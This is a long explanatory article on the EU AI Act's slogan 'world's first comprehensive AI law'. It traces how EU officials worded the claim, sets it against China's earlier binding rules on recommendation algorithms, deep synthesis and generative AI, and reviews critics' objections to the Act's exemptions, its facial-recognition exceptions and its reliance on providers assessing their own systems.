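# "World's first comprehensive AI law": the EU's claim for its AI Act and the critics of that claim

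## How EU officials came to call the AI Act a world first, 2021 to 2024

European Union institutions describe the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence (formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), as "the world's first comprehensive AI law". The phrase appears in the first sentence of *EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's public explainer page. "First" is open to dispute because China already had binding rules for particular uses of AI when the EU agreed on the content of its law. Critics also object to "comprehensive" because the Act entirely excludes some fields, including military AI, and puts no new duties on most AI systems.

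### From proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, then negotiate over the draft and must both pass the same text.

The European Commission had no plans for an AI law when it published its first AI strategy in 2018. The legal scholar Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, attributes the change to gaps in existing law that the Commission's own expert group had pointed out, demands from civil society organisations for mandatory duties, and some companies' wish for legal certainty. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had also promised AI legislation in her programme for 2019 to 2024. The Commission cited that promise to justify the bill in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206*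 (2021).

The Commission published the bill on 21 April 2021. The Council settled its negotiating position in December 2022, and Parliament settled its own on 14 June 2023. Late on 8 December 2023 the two institutions reached a political agreement, a deal on the bill's content that comes before the formal votes. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, said the final round lasted 37 hours (Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*). Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. According to European Sources Online, they signed it on 13 June, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

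The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply only from several later dates. Under the original timetable, the bans applied from 2 February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, and most of the rest from 2 August 2026, as KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* and Smuha set out. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since changed that timetable.

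### Risk tiers and product safety

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, and the duties grow with the risk.

- **Banned practices.** One example is social scoring, in which someone grades people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics.
- **High-risk systems.** Software that sorts CVs for an employer belongs here. Before selling such a system, the provider must set up risk management, check the quality of the data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure.
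- **Systems with transparency duties.** A person who talks to a chatbot must be able to know that it is a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters carry no new duties. The Commission expected the "vast majority" of AI systems to fall into this tier.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Legislators added it to the 2021 bill after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If a model could pose a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from its capabilities and reach, the provider must also evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Fines under the Act run up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide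 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Smuha calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart". The EU already regulates toys, lifts and medical devices by setting common requirements that makers must meet before selling anywhere in the single market. The legislators applied the same method to AI. If a provider follows the official technical standards, its system is presumed to comply, and member states may add their own restrictions only where the Act allows it. The legislators also state in the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the Act's articles, that it complements existing law on data protection, consumer protection and employment without replacing it. So the Act does not gather all European law on AI into one code, which is one possible meaning of "comprehensive".

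The Act is usually called "comprehensive" because it is what lawyers call "horizontal", meaning that it covers a technology across all sectors, instead of leaving uses such as medical software and hiring tools to separate laws. Smuha writes that people herald the Act as the first instrument of its kind because it regulates AI "across sectors rather than focusing on a specific application domain". The briefing *Artificial intelligence act*, from the series EU Legislation in Progress, describes it as "the first ever attempt to enact a horizontal regulation of AI". The law firm White & Case used both adjectives in the title of its client alert *Dawn of the EU's AI Act*, which announced the "world's first comprehensive horizontal AI regulation". In this sense, the claim is about the range of sectors covered, and a horizontal law can still place no obligations on some systems, such as spam filters.

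### The wording, step by step

The European Commission's April 2021 press release for the bill, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), called it "the first-ever legal framework on AI". The release did not add "worldwide" to that phrase, though it promised that the rules would "set the highest standard worldwide". It also did not call the bill comprehensive, a word it used only for an update to a separate plan for coordinating AI policy and investment.

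Parliament made the global claim explicit in May 2023, when two of its committees backed a draft position. Its press release, *AI Act*, said of the rules that "once approved, they will be the world's first rules on Artificial Intelligence". Dragos Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, called it the first legislation "of this kind worldwide".

The full slogan was in use by the summer of 2023. The web address of Parliament's explainer carries a date in June of that year, and NUNS, a Serbian journalists' association, republished the page when talks with the Council were about to begin. That copy, *EU AI Act*, has "the world's first comprehensive AI law" at the top. Further down, it says that the Commission had proposed "the first EU regulatory framework for AI" and that the EU's rules would be "the world's first rules on AI". The page therefore made three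 claims of different scope. Parliament has since updated it, but it still opens with the narrower claim about a comprehensive law, and its section on dates still says that the EU adopted "the world's first rules on AI" in June 2024.

EU officials made several versions of the claim within about a day of the political agreement of December 2023. Breton made the first on the night of the deal, saying the EU was now "the first continent to set clear rules" for using AI. He also said it was first with a "binding but balanced framework" for general-purpose models specifically. In the European Commission's release, *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, von der Leyen called the Act "the first-ever comprehensive legal framework on Artificial Intelligence worldwide". In the same release, the Commission said it expected its new AI Office, together with national authorities,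 to be "the first body globally that enforces binding rules on AI".

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its press release on the deal, quoted Parliament's two negotiators. Brando Benifei, who steered the bill with Tudorache, used the technical term and spoke of "the world's first horizontal legislation on artificial intelligence". Tudorache spoke of "robust regulation". The headline of the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) referred to "the first rules for AI in the world". The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, made the broadest claim in the title of its *World’s First AI Law*.

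In March 2024 Benifei dropped the word "horizontal". The day before the vote, he told Parliament, "We finally have the world's first binding law on artificial intelligence", according to the European Parliament's press release on the result, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Members passed the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

The Council approved the Act on 21 May, and the Council of the EU's *AI Act* (2024) carried the headline "first worldwide rules on AI". The rules do not apply worldwide, as the headline literally says, but they do bind foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. JURIST's *EU officially approves world’s first landmark AI legislation* (2024) reports that Petra De Sutter, the Belgian deputy prime minister, called the day historic, "without exaggerating", and the Act "the first law of its kind in the world". When the Act entered into force on 1 August, the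 European Commission's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) called it "the world's first comprehensive regulation on artificial intelligence".

These phrases look interchangeable, and officials used them that way. They are different claims, and different facts would refute them.

| Wording | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "First comprehensive law" | Nobody had earlier passed a law on AI across sectors | An earlier cross-sector AI law anywhere |
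| "First binding law" | Nobody had earlier passed an AI law with legal force | An earlier binding AI law, even for a single use |
| "First rules" | Nobody had earlier made rules on AI | Any earlier set of AI rules |
| "First continent" | No other continent had set clear rules | Earlier rules for another continent; a single country's rules would not count |

"First rules" is the easiest version of the claim to refute. "First continent" is the hardest, partly because it compares the EU with very few others, though the EU is not a continent. The Commission's main announcements included "comprehensive" from December 2023 onwards, the Council's headlines kept to "first rules", and Parliament used both. The claim did not get more careful as the law neared completion, since Benifei's "horizontal" in December 2023 was easier to defend than his "binding" in March 2024.

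Officials also differed on when the EU became first. The committees' release in May 2023 correctly made the claim conditional with the words "once approved". Von der Leyen and Benifei both made the claim before the Act imposed duties on anyone. She wrote that the Act "is" the first comprehensive framework when negotiators had only just agreed on its content, and he said "we finally have" more than four months before it entered into force.

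### Why being first mattered

EU officials wanted other countries to follow, and they had a precedent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018 and became the working standard for many of the world's largest companies. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, wrote a book about this kind of influence, *The Brussels Effect*, and its title became the common name for it. When the Commission proposed the AI Act, she told Fortune (2021) that in some instances it was likely to become "the global standard".

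*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two ways the effect can work. In the de facto version, companies also change the products they sell outside the EU, because running two versions costs more than running one. Bradford made this argument about the AI Act in *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by Connecticut Public, saying that retraining separate models for separate markets is inefficient. In the de jure version, other governments write similar laws. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both for parts of the Act. They thought the Act might matter most as the first working definition of what "trustworthy" AI requires in practice, which is a reason to care which law comes first. They described the coming EU regime as "among the first, most stringent,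 and most comprehensive", a more careful claim than the slogan.

Officials also publicly linked legislating first to setting a global standard. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said in the 2021 press release that the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms". The Council said in December 2023 that, as the first proposal of its kind, the Act could set a global standard "just as the GDPR has done". Breton was the most blunt, writing that companies backed by non-EU countries had tried to discourage the EU from legislating because they knew that whoever makes rules first has a "first-mover advantage in setting the global standard".

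Outside analysts describe a similar motive. According to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, some EU policymakers regarded a worldwide standard as a critical goal, and some spoke of a "race to regulate AI". The political scientist Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) reports that the Act's supporters presented it as likely to define the global standard. Breton's statement and the Council's sentence make standard-setting the best-documented motive, though none of this proves that a press officer chose the word "first" with the Brussels effect in mind. Officials also had ordinary political reasons to boast, because European elections were due in June 2024 and, as the Associated Press described it, they were under pressure to secure a victory for their flagship bill. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports few imitators so far, with Peru the most prominent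 and similar bills in Canada and Brazil.

### How the press handled the phrase

Many news organisations adopted the claim as their own. As early as June 2023, the Associated Press wrote of the "world's first set of comprehensive rules" in a story that WHYY ran as *How Europe is leading the world in the push to regulate AI*, and it used nearly the same words for the December agreement. Others used the broader version of the claim, without the word "comprehensive". The Italian news agency ANSA ran the headline *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023), and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle announced the "world's first legal framework" on AI in *EU approves first AI law* (2024).

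Some headlines did not match their articles. Fox Business' *European lawmakers pass AI Act, world's first comprehensive AI law* opens by calling the Act "the world's most comprehensive legislation yet", which allows for earlier laws. The BBC's *MEPs approve world's first comprehensive AI law*, from March 2024, is similar. In it, McCallum, McMahon and Singleton noted that China had already introduced "a patchwork of AI laws" and judged that the EU had now gone further, which is a fair case for "comprehensive". A few lines later, though, they quoted without comment an analyst at the research firm Forrester who called the Act "the world's first and only set of binding requirements to mitigate AI risks".

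Fewer writers attributed the claim. Hughes (2023) wrote in *EU AI draft law* that the bill was "billed as" the world's first comprehensive AI law. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s landmark AI Act comes into force* (2024) opens with "What the EU is describing as". Hughes also quoted a more modest claim by Deirdre Clune, a member of Parliament. She told her colleagues in June 2023, the month Parliament's explainer page appeared, that the bill was "among the first global attempts to regulate AI".

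Bloomberg was the most careful of the large outlets. Its March 2024 headline, *World’s Most Extensive AI Rules Approved in EU Despite Criticism* (Bloomberg Law 2024), used "most extensive" where others used "first". On the night of the December 2023 agreement, its reporter Deutsch (2023), in *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT*, described the rules as the most comprehensive AI regulation "in the western world" and the first firm guardrails "outside of Asia". The Associated Press, covering the same deal, listed China among the governments that had "jumped in with their own proposals" and were "still catching up to Europe". Deutsch's description was more accurate, because China already had binding rules in force.

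## China's binding AI rules of 2021 to 2023

When EU negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, companies in China already had to follow three sets of binding rules on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, led the work on all three and issued each jointly with other ministries. They are departmental rules, which rank below laws passed by the national legislature.

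| Rules | Signed | In effect | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation-algorithm provisions | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Companies that use algorithms to select, rank or generate information for internet users, or to dispatch work |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Companies whose online services use AI to create or alter text, images, sound or video, and their technical suppliers |
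| Interim measures on generative AI | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China |

### What the rules require

Recommendation algorithms choose what people see in news feeds, online shops and search results. Under the 2022 provisions, which Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated into English, a company must either let users opt out of targeting based on their personal characteristics or give them a convenient way to switch the recommendations off. Users can also delete the tags a service has attached to them. A company that assigns work by algorithm must protect its workers' pay and rest, and a seller may not use an algorithm to set unreasonably different prices based on customers' habits.

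Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, finds that the provisions originated in the Communist Party's worry that Toutiao, a news app run by algorithm, was weakening the Party's control over which stories people read, rather than in a concern for protecting users. Under the provisions, companies must therefore promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of popular searches. The clause on workers came later, after a 2020 magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms endangered couriers. The provisions cover AI only in internet information services, so they do not apply to the software in a medical scanner, for example.

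"Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for using deep learning and similar techniques to generate or alter content. According to Sheehan, Chinese technology companies persuaded regulators to use it instead of the more ominous "deepfakes". The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), reproduced in the AI-law archive AGORA, require providers to verify users' real identities and review what users enter and what the system produces. Providers must put a conspicuous label on content that might mislead the public. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt the user to get consent from the person concerned. The rules do not cover systems that only analyse or classify material.

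China issued its interim measures on generative AI about seven months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and take steps against discrimination when they design and train a model (AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The measures define forbidden content broadly, including content that harms "the nation's image". Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. Regulators added this exemption to the April 2023 draft after a public consultation, according to Zou and Zhang (January 2025).

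### The algorithm registry

The recommendation-algorithm provisions also set up a registry that the two later sets of rules use. It covers services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could sway opinion or move people to act together.

A company has ten working days after launching such a service to file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, its own assessment of the algorithm and the information it plans to make public. If the file is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to register it, publish it and issue a number. The company must then show that number on its website or app and report any later change within ten working days. If the company filed false information, the regulator cancels the registration and, in serious cases, can fine the company.

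As written in 2022, this rule requires companies to notify the regulator after launch, and the regulator checks at the filing stage that the papers are complete. But the same companies must also carry out a security assessment, and officials can order them to fix problems. The deep synthesis provisions extended the duty to notify to technical suppliers, and the 2023 measures extended it to generative AI services that could sway the public. Sheehan calls the registry a "cornerstone" of Chinese AI governance.

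### Who says that China was first

The best-known claim that China was first comes from Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In a February 2024 paper, he called China "the first country to implement detailed, binding regulations" for widely used kinds of AI. He dated this to 2021 and 2022, when officials signed the first two sets of rules, each of which took effect the following year. Elsewhere in the paper, he more cautiously describes the Chinese rules as "some of the first major moves by an AI power".

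Zou and Zhang call the 2023 measures the first legally binding instrument in the world aimed specifically at generative AI. China probably had such an instrument a few months earlier, because the deep synthesis provisions already covered technology for generating text, including "question-and-answer dialogues", and Sheehan treats deep synthesis as an earlier name for generative AI. If he is right, China had binding rules on generative AI in effect by January 2023.

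Chinese officials and newspapers have also claimed world firsts, usually for one set of rules at a time. Two days after the recommendation-algorithm provisions took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a commentary, *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, which called them "the first of its kind in the world". A day earlier, the news site Guancha had published an article by the writer Xiong Jie, which the think tank CSIS translated as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. Xiong believed the provisions were the first law anywhere to put specific limits on recommendation algorithms, and noted that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which also dealt with targeted advertising, was still some way from adoption. In August 2023, *First of Its Kind Regulation for Generative AI* (Li, 2023), a report in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, also called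 the generative AI measures the "first of its kind in the world".

These claims are narrower than the EU's because each concerns a single kind of AI. Chinese state media also did not make them consistently. On the day the generative AI measures took effect, state broadcaster CGTN's *China's new rules on generative AI go into effect* (2023) presented the measures as part of a "global trend" that included the EU's bill.

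Global Times, a state-run newspaper, did not dispute the slogan when the European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024. *EU's AI law tackles potential risks* (2024) reported that Parliament had "dubbed" the Act "the world's first comprehensive AI law", which attributed the claim without endorsing it. Near the end, the article mentioned that China "has rolled out a slew of AI regulations", but not that they came earlier. It focused more on what the Act would cost Chinese companies that sell in Europe, and quoted a Beijing researcher, Liu Wei, who praised the Act as being at the forefront of dealing with AI's risks.

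### Do separate rules count?

The EU's defenders can reasonably reply that each Chinese instrument covers one group of uses, while the AI Act covers AI across sectors. The Chinese rules also have a lower legal rank. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classes the deep synthesis provisions as a "departmental rule", and under the recommendation-algorithm provisions, any law or higher regulation that differs prevails. Sheehan notes that the term "artificial intelligence" never appears in those provisions, which he considers "as much about internet regulation as AI". The 2023 measures use the term but apply only to services for the public.

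The lower rank of China's departmental rules does little to support the EU's claim to have been first with binding rules, because Chinese companies must still obey them. Under the recommendation-algorithm provisions, if a company refuses to correct certain violations, officials can suspend updates to its service and, where no higher law already sets a penalty, fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The top fine, worth about €14,000 at the time, is far below the AI Act's maximum of €35 million or more, but it is still a legal sanction. Under the generative AI measures, officials can suspend the service itself.

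There is some evidence that companies complied. By the time the 2022 provisions took effect, Xiong had found and tested the new switches for turning off recommendations on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and Taobao, a shopping platform. Xiong needed some time to find them despite working in IT, and with recommendations off, Zhihu's main page offered no more than three new items a day. Xiong suspected that the company was trying to wear users down until they turned recommendations back on, and doubted that regulators could tell whether companies had really audited their algorithms. One person's test of a few apps is weak evidence about compliance in general, but the rules had visibly changed some products almost three years before the first duties under the AI Act applied.

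The missing term "artificial intelligence" matters even less. Sheehan himself says the provisions are "inextricably linked to AI", because the platforms' adoption of machine learning made regulators want them. The AI Act's definition of an AI system also lists "recommendations" among the possible outputs. In any case, the generative AI measures have "artificial intelligence" in their title and took effect nearly four months before the EU's political agreement.

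The point about scope is much stronger. Together, the three instruments cover much of the AI that consumers meet: feeds, search results, prices, delivery apps, face-swapping tools and chatbots. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* says they function together as substantive regulation of AI products and services "in the absence of a general law on AI". In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang counts China's rules among the world's "earliest and most comprehensive", although she thinks recent ones, including the generative AI measures, offer the public little protection.

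But the three together do not form a horizontal law, meaning a single law for all sectors. For example, an employer's own software for sorting job applications falls outside all three because it supplies no information to internet users, need not generate any content, and is not offered to the public. Under the AI Act, the same software is a high-risk system with a long list of duties. Much of the AI in hospitals, banks and factories is outside the Chinese instruments for the same reasons. Sheehan notes that China has begun to deal with some other fields, such as medicine and autonomous vehicles, through separate policies.

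The Chinese rules do not contradict "first comprehensive law" or Benifei's "first horizontal legislation". The claim in the Council's headline, "the first rules for AI in the world", is false because China's rules came earlier. Benifei's "first binding law" is also false unless "law" means only an act passed by a legislature, and few people who heard him in Parliament would have understood it so narrowly. The Commission was also wrong to predict that EU authorities would be the first to enforce such rules, since China's regulator had held enforcement powers since March 2022.

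Breton's claim that the EU was first to regulate general-purpose models is harder to settle. The Chinese measures regulate services to the public, whereas the AI Act regulates the models themselves. The difference is smaller in practice, because the Chinese duties on training data apply to the models behind those services, and a company that provides its service through a programming interface counts as a provider.

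### Where China stands now

China has kept adding separate instruments. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued rules on labelling AI-generated content, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cite the earlier provisions as part of their legal basis. The law firm Morrison Foerster also lists final measures on AI services that simulate human personalities and emotions. The legislature has added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The article commits the state in general terms to supporting AI research and strengthening safety supervision, but it does not turn the law into an AI code.

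China still has no national law dedicated to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a news report of 4 November. Officials have promised one repeatedly this year. On 31 July a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that work on the AI law would speed up, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Three weeks later Sun (2026), the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, said in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* that China was "accelerating law-making in the field of AI". On 6 November the legislature ratified an agreement on AI, but it establishes an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, as People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports.

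On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses of AI, Caixin reports. So Chinese officials do not regard their existing rules as a comprehensive AI law.

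## Critics of the Act's scope and strength, 2024 to 2025

The Act's best-known critics objected to the word "comprehensive" and to EU officials' promises of protection, but mostly did not dispute "first". Some of their objections concern scope, because the Act does not apply to certain kinds of AI. Others concern strength, with critics arguing that the Act's requirements are too weak or rely too much on trusting companies.

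Only the objections about scope can refute the slogan, since a law can be both comprehensive and weak. The objections about strength count against a different claim, that the Act achieves one of its stated purposes, "ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 1, in Eduverse's online copy of the amended text, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*).

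On 3 April 2024, three weeks after Parliament's vote, a coalition that included Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now published a joint analysis, *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (AlgorithmWatch, 2024). Access Now titled its own press release "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement". The coalition did accept that the Act was a horizontal law, and it urged lawmakers elsewhere who were "also considering" such rules to learn from the EU's mistakes.

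Academic critics also acknowledged the Act's historical significance. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, blames lobbying by large technology companies and member states for weakening the Act, but still describes it as "one of the first comprehensive and legally enforceable frameworks worldwide", a claim only slightly weaker than the slogan. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, are more guarded and write that the EU was "purporting to create" a comprehensive regime. Both had worked with the expert group that advised the Commission on AI ethics, Yeung as a member and Smuha as its coordinator. Their chapter is mainly about the Act's strength, and Smuha elsewhere calls the Act a "landmark regulation".

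### What the Act leaves out

The Act's main exclusions are in *Article 2 Scope*. The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor. This excludes autonomous weapons and a spy agency's software for sifting intercepted calls. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells one product to both police forces and intelligence agencies must still comply. According to a recital that the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, a system sold for civilian or police work also falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security.

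The legislators give their justification in *Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They cite Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. For military uses, they also cite the special character of defence policy, which is subject to international law. If they are right, no EU law on AI could have covered these fields.

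AlgorithmWatch and its partners reply that the treaties do not justify such a broad exemption, and that the EU's Court of Justice requires governments to justify exceptions case by case. They fear that a government could invoke national security to introduce mass biometric surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards, and they see no clear national procedure for checking whether the threat is real. Their argument seems strongest for private contractors, whom the Act exempts along with the state. Both sides agree that the exemption leaves a gap, but they disagree about whether the EU could have avoided it.

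Article 2 also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing on any system before it goes on sale, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. Smuha and Yeung object that research projects can harm people too, and that many problematic ones never come before a university ethics committee. Other EU law, such as data protection rules, still applies to the excluded research and testing.

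A lesser-known exclusion is harder to reconcile with the claim that the Act works across sectors. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in cars, aircraft and several other products. Legislators are supposed to write matching requirements into the separate laws on those products. In July 2026 the European Union's amending regulation added machinery to this group, and its recitals describe the change as a move to "a sectoral approach". The defence is that the requirements still reach these industries through the product laws. For machinery, the Commission must put equivalent rules in place by August 2028.

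Wachter also lists uses that the Act does not treat as high-risk, including recommender systems, most types of insurance, and pricing algorithms. China's 2022 provisions already covered recommendations and some pricing practices. The EU regulates recommender systems on the largest platforms through a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

The Commission may add to the list of high-risk uses, but only within eight fixed areas such as employment, education and policing. Smuha and Yeung point out that until it does so, member states cannot in principle fill the gaps with their own AI laws. Member states may still pass laws that protect workers better.

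Two further complaints concern people outside the EU or trying to enter it. AlgorithmWatch and its partners note that AI systems in the EU's large migration and security databases need not comply until 2030. The databases include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and ETIAS, which authorises visa-free travel. The groups also object that EU companies may export systems that the EU bans at home. Wachter reports that the negotiators discussed a ban on such exports but did not adopt one. She calls this a missed opportunity, since the EU was then preparing to ban products made with forced labour. The omission is less surprising in a product-safety law, which normally protects people in the market where the product is sold.

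Whether these gaps refute the slogan depends on what "comprehensive" means. If it means that the Act covers all AI, the military exclusion alone makes the slogan false. The gaps don't refute the slogan if it means that one law covers many sectors, which is how Benifei and most lawyers used the idea. The Act applies to recruitment, schools, credit scoring, policing and courts, and a general law can have exceptions. Its treatment of cars, aircraft and machinery weakens even this reading, but only slightly. Officials rarely explained which meaning they intended, and a member of the public could easily have assumed the first.

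### The exceptions for live facial recognition

The bans are the strictest part of the Act, and the ban on live facial recognition was among the most disputed. It covers what the Act calls "real-time" remote biometric identification, which means identifying people live and at a distance from features such as their faces. The Commission's 2021 bill would have banned police from doing this in public places, with three exceptions. Parliament tried to delete the exceptions, but the negotiators kept them.

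As the Act now stands, police may use live facial recognition in public for three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of crime;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in a crime that the Act lists, if the maximum sentence for it is at least four years (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*).

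A court or an independent authority must normally approve the use in advance. The ban is also narrower than it sounds because it applies only to law enforcement and, as WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out, covers the use of these systems but not their sale. A supermarket that wants to recognise shoplifters is subject to data protection law instead.

Smuha and Yeung object to the exceptions on practical grounds. They argue that authorities must install suitable cameras in public places to be ready for an emergency, and can then easily use them for other purposes. AlgorithmWatch and its partners add that the Act does not ban identification from recordings, which they consider just as invasive. In their reading, one of the safeguards would let police run such a search on the mere suspicion of any crime.

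The coalition also claims that the Act "paves the way to legalise" some live uses for the first time in the EU. This is only partly fair, because the exceptions do not authorise anything by themselves. Police also need a national law that permits the practice, and in a country without such a law, the ban has no exceptions. The critics are right that the EU chose a partial ban when Parliament had asked for a full one, but a partial ban is still more than the EU had before.

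### Companies that assess themselves

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, so how much the Act covers depends largely on who decides which systems are high-risk. Under the 2021 bill, any system intended for a listed use was automatically high-risk. In 2022 the Council proposed letting providers judge whether their own systems were high-risk, and Parliament kept the idea despite criticism from its own legal office.

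The result is the "filter" in Article 6(3). A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, even though the system is on the list, if it does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- it does preparatory work.

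A tool that converts CVs into a common format might not count as high-risk, but one that ranks the candidates would, because the Act always treats a system that profiles individuals as high-risk.

The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but it can sell the system without prior approval. Wachter calls the four conditions "very vague and far reaching" and doubts that the authorities will have the time or money to check what companies claim.

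Defenders can point out that national authorities may demand the provider's assessment. The Commission must also delete any of the four conditions if concrete evidence shows this is necessary to maintain protection, according to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. However, the July 2026 amendments removed two of the items providers had to enter in the database. How often companies will rely on the filter is unknown, because the high-risk rules for listed uses now apply only from December 2027.

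The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the checking itself. It signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark that also appears on toys and kettles, and may then sell the system throughout the EU. The provider must also judge whether the remaining risk to people's rights is "acceptable". Smuha and Yeung question whether a company should make that judgement when other people will suffer the harm.

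Critics support their doubts with evidence from other products. A 2018 study by Larson and Jordan compared toy recalls in the EU, where makers certify their own toys, with those in the United States, which requires independent testing. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. This evidence is suggestive but not very strong, since frequent recalls may partly reflect active inspectors, and hiring software is quite different from toys.

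Smuha and Yeung acknowledge that outside checks can fail too. A reputable German body certified breast implants from the company PIP that contained industrial silicone, and about 40,000 women in France received them. The certifier had audited PIP's quality management and was not required to inspect the implants. The case suggests that an outside auditor would not be enough if it looked only at paperwork.

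The critics disagree about when providers may assess their own systems. Smuha and Yeung write that providers of biometric identification systems must use an outside body, while Wachter writes that this is no longer mandatory. Both claims are partly right. Under Article 43, these providers may assess themselves if they have fully applied official technical standards, and otherwise they must use an outside body. Wachter also sees no way to make outside assessment compulsory for other systems in future. She appears to be mistaken, because the same article empowers the Commission to extend the requirement.

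Following the Act's technical standards counts as compliance unless someone shows otherwise, so in practice the standards will determine much of what the Act requires. Private bodies write them, and according to Wachter most members of the working groups come from industry, while civil society groups attend as observers without a vote. Smuha and Yeung doubt that engineers can set measurable thresholds for fundamental rights as they can for chemicals or machines.

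The usual reply is that the standards and lists can be revised, and the EU has revised even the bans. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also prohibited AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent and systems for making child sexual abuse material. Once a product is on sale, public authorities can order the company to withdraw it, and for most breaches they can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover (Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*). But they can use these powers only when there is reason to suspect a problem. Self-assessment makes the Act weaker than a licensing system like the one for medicines, but no less comprehensive.

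### Secret entries and limited remedies

The Act sets up a public database of high-risk systems, but providers and authorities in policing, migration, asylum and border control enter less information, in a section that only supervisors can read, not journalists or the people affected. AlgorithmWatch and its partners object that the public will not even learn that an authority is using a high-risk system in the areas where they consider the danger to rights greatest. Police and migration authorities also do not have to publish a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessments, which public bodies must carry out before using most high-risk systems.

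The 2021 bill gave individuals no rights. Parliament secured some during the negotiations, and Wachter, though critical of the Act, calls them "a great step". Anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. People can also ask for an explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk system and had legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right covers most of the kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act.

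The coalition replies that these remedies are weak. An explanation does not reverse the decision, and it is unclear how well the authorities will be able to act on complaints. The coalition's claim that public interest organisations cannot complain looks wrong, because the right belongs to "natural and legal persons", as Smuha and Yeung note, and an organisation is a legal person. The Act does not itself give victims a right to compensation, and the Commission has since withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

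### One emotion-recognition system, four users

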